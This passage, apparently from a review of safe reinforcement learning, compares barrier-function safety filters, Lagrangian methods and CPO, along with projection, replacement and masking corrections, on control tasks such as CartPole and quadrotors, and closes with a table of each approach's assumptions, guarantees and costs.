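The filter's clearest advantages were on CartPole, but they depend on how safety is measured, because its barrier probably allowed the cart a wider range than the task does. Measured by the task's own cost, the filtered agent averaged 23.9 per episode on tracking, while the agent with the fixed penalty averaged 2.5 with a similar return. On balancing, the filtered agent had a cost of 9.6 and the Lagrangian agent 1.7, but the Lagrangian agent's low return may mean that its episodes ended early.

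The ranking is different when the equations of motion are exact. In Yun and colleagues' quadrotor test, the barrier filters kept every episode safe and the Lagrangian method did not. So far, the accuracy of the dynamics model has predicted the outcome better than the choice between a barrier and a penalty.

### Nearest action or any safe action

The nearest permitted action may not be the best correction for learning. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three kinds of correction, all with the same means of checking safety. For the braking car at 2.5 m and 1.5 m/s, where the barrier rule permits accelerations from −2 to −1, a proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² leads to different results:

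- **Projection** returns the nearest safe action, −1.
- **Replacement** returns a random action between −2 and −1, or the action of a fixed emergency controller, such as full braking.
- **Masking** prevents the proposal, because the policy can choose only between −2 and −1 in the first place.

Krasowski and colleagues tested these methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position. Every method kept the system safe. Replacement had the highest average reward over five learning algorithms, although it ignores the policy's proposed action, and a reward penalty for each correction improved the results further. Both tasks involve stabilizing a system, so random safe actions may hurt performance little, but in a navigation task they could take the robot away from its goal.

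All these methods need a model that covers every way the real system could behave, including its disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues consider methods without guarantees the only option when no such model exists, and think they can also be useful when unsafe actions do no serious damage.

### Requirements, guarantees and costs

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues record the assumptions and guarantees of each method. The methods with a per-step guarantee during training assume, for example, known equations, an exact simulator or bounds on how quickly the dynamics can vary. Lagrangian methods make no such assumption and have no such guarantee. The table below groups the approaches by what a designer has to supply:

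| Approach | What the designer must supply | Safety during training | Safety after training | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter with known equations | Equations of motion and a feasible barrier function | Every step, if the model is right and the time step is accounted for | The same, while the filter stays in place | Lower reward if the barrier is cautious; possible deadlocks |
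| Filter that searches a simulator | A matching simulator, obstacle positions and a feasible safety index | Every step, under the theorem's assumptions | The same, while the filter and the simulator stay in place | Many simulated trials per correction |
| Filter with a learned model | Data from the states the policy will visit, and an error margin | At best a probability; often only a measured rate | The same | Unprotected data collection; failure where the model is poor |
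| Lagrangian method | A cost signal and a limit | None | Average cost near the limit, with violations even at a limit of zero | Unsafe training; unstable penalty weight |
| CPO | A cost signal and a limit | Approximate limit on average cost, often exceeded | Average cost near the limit | Little or no learning on the four-legged robot |
| Lagrangian method or CPO with a searched cost | A cost signal, obstacle sensors and a simulator for the search | None | No measured violations on most tasks tested, without proof | 100 training runs per generation; lower return |
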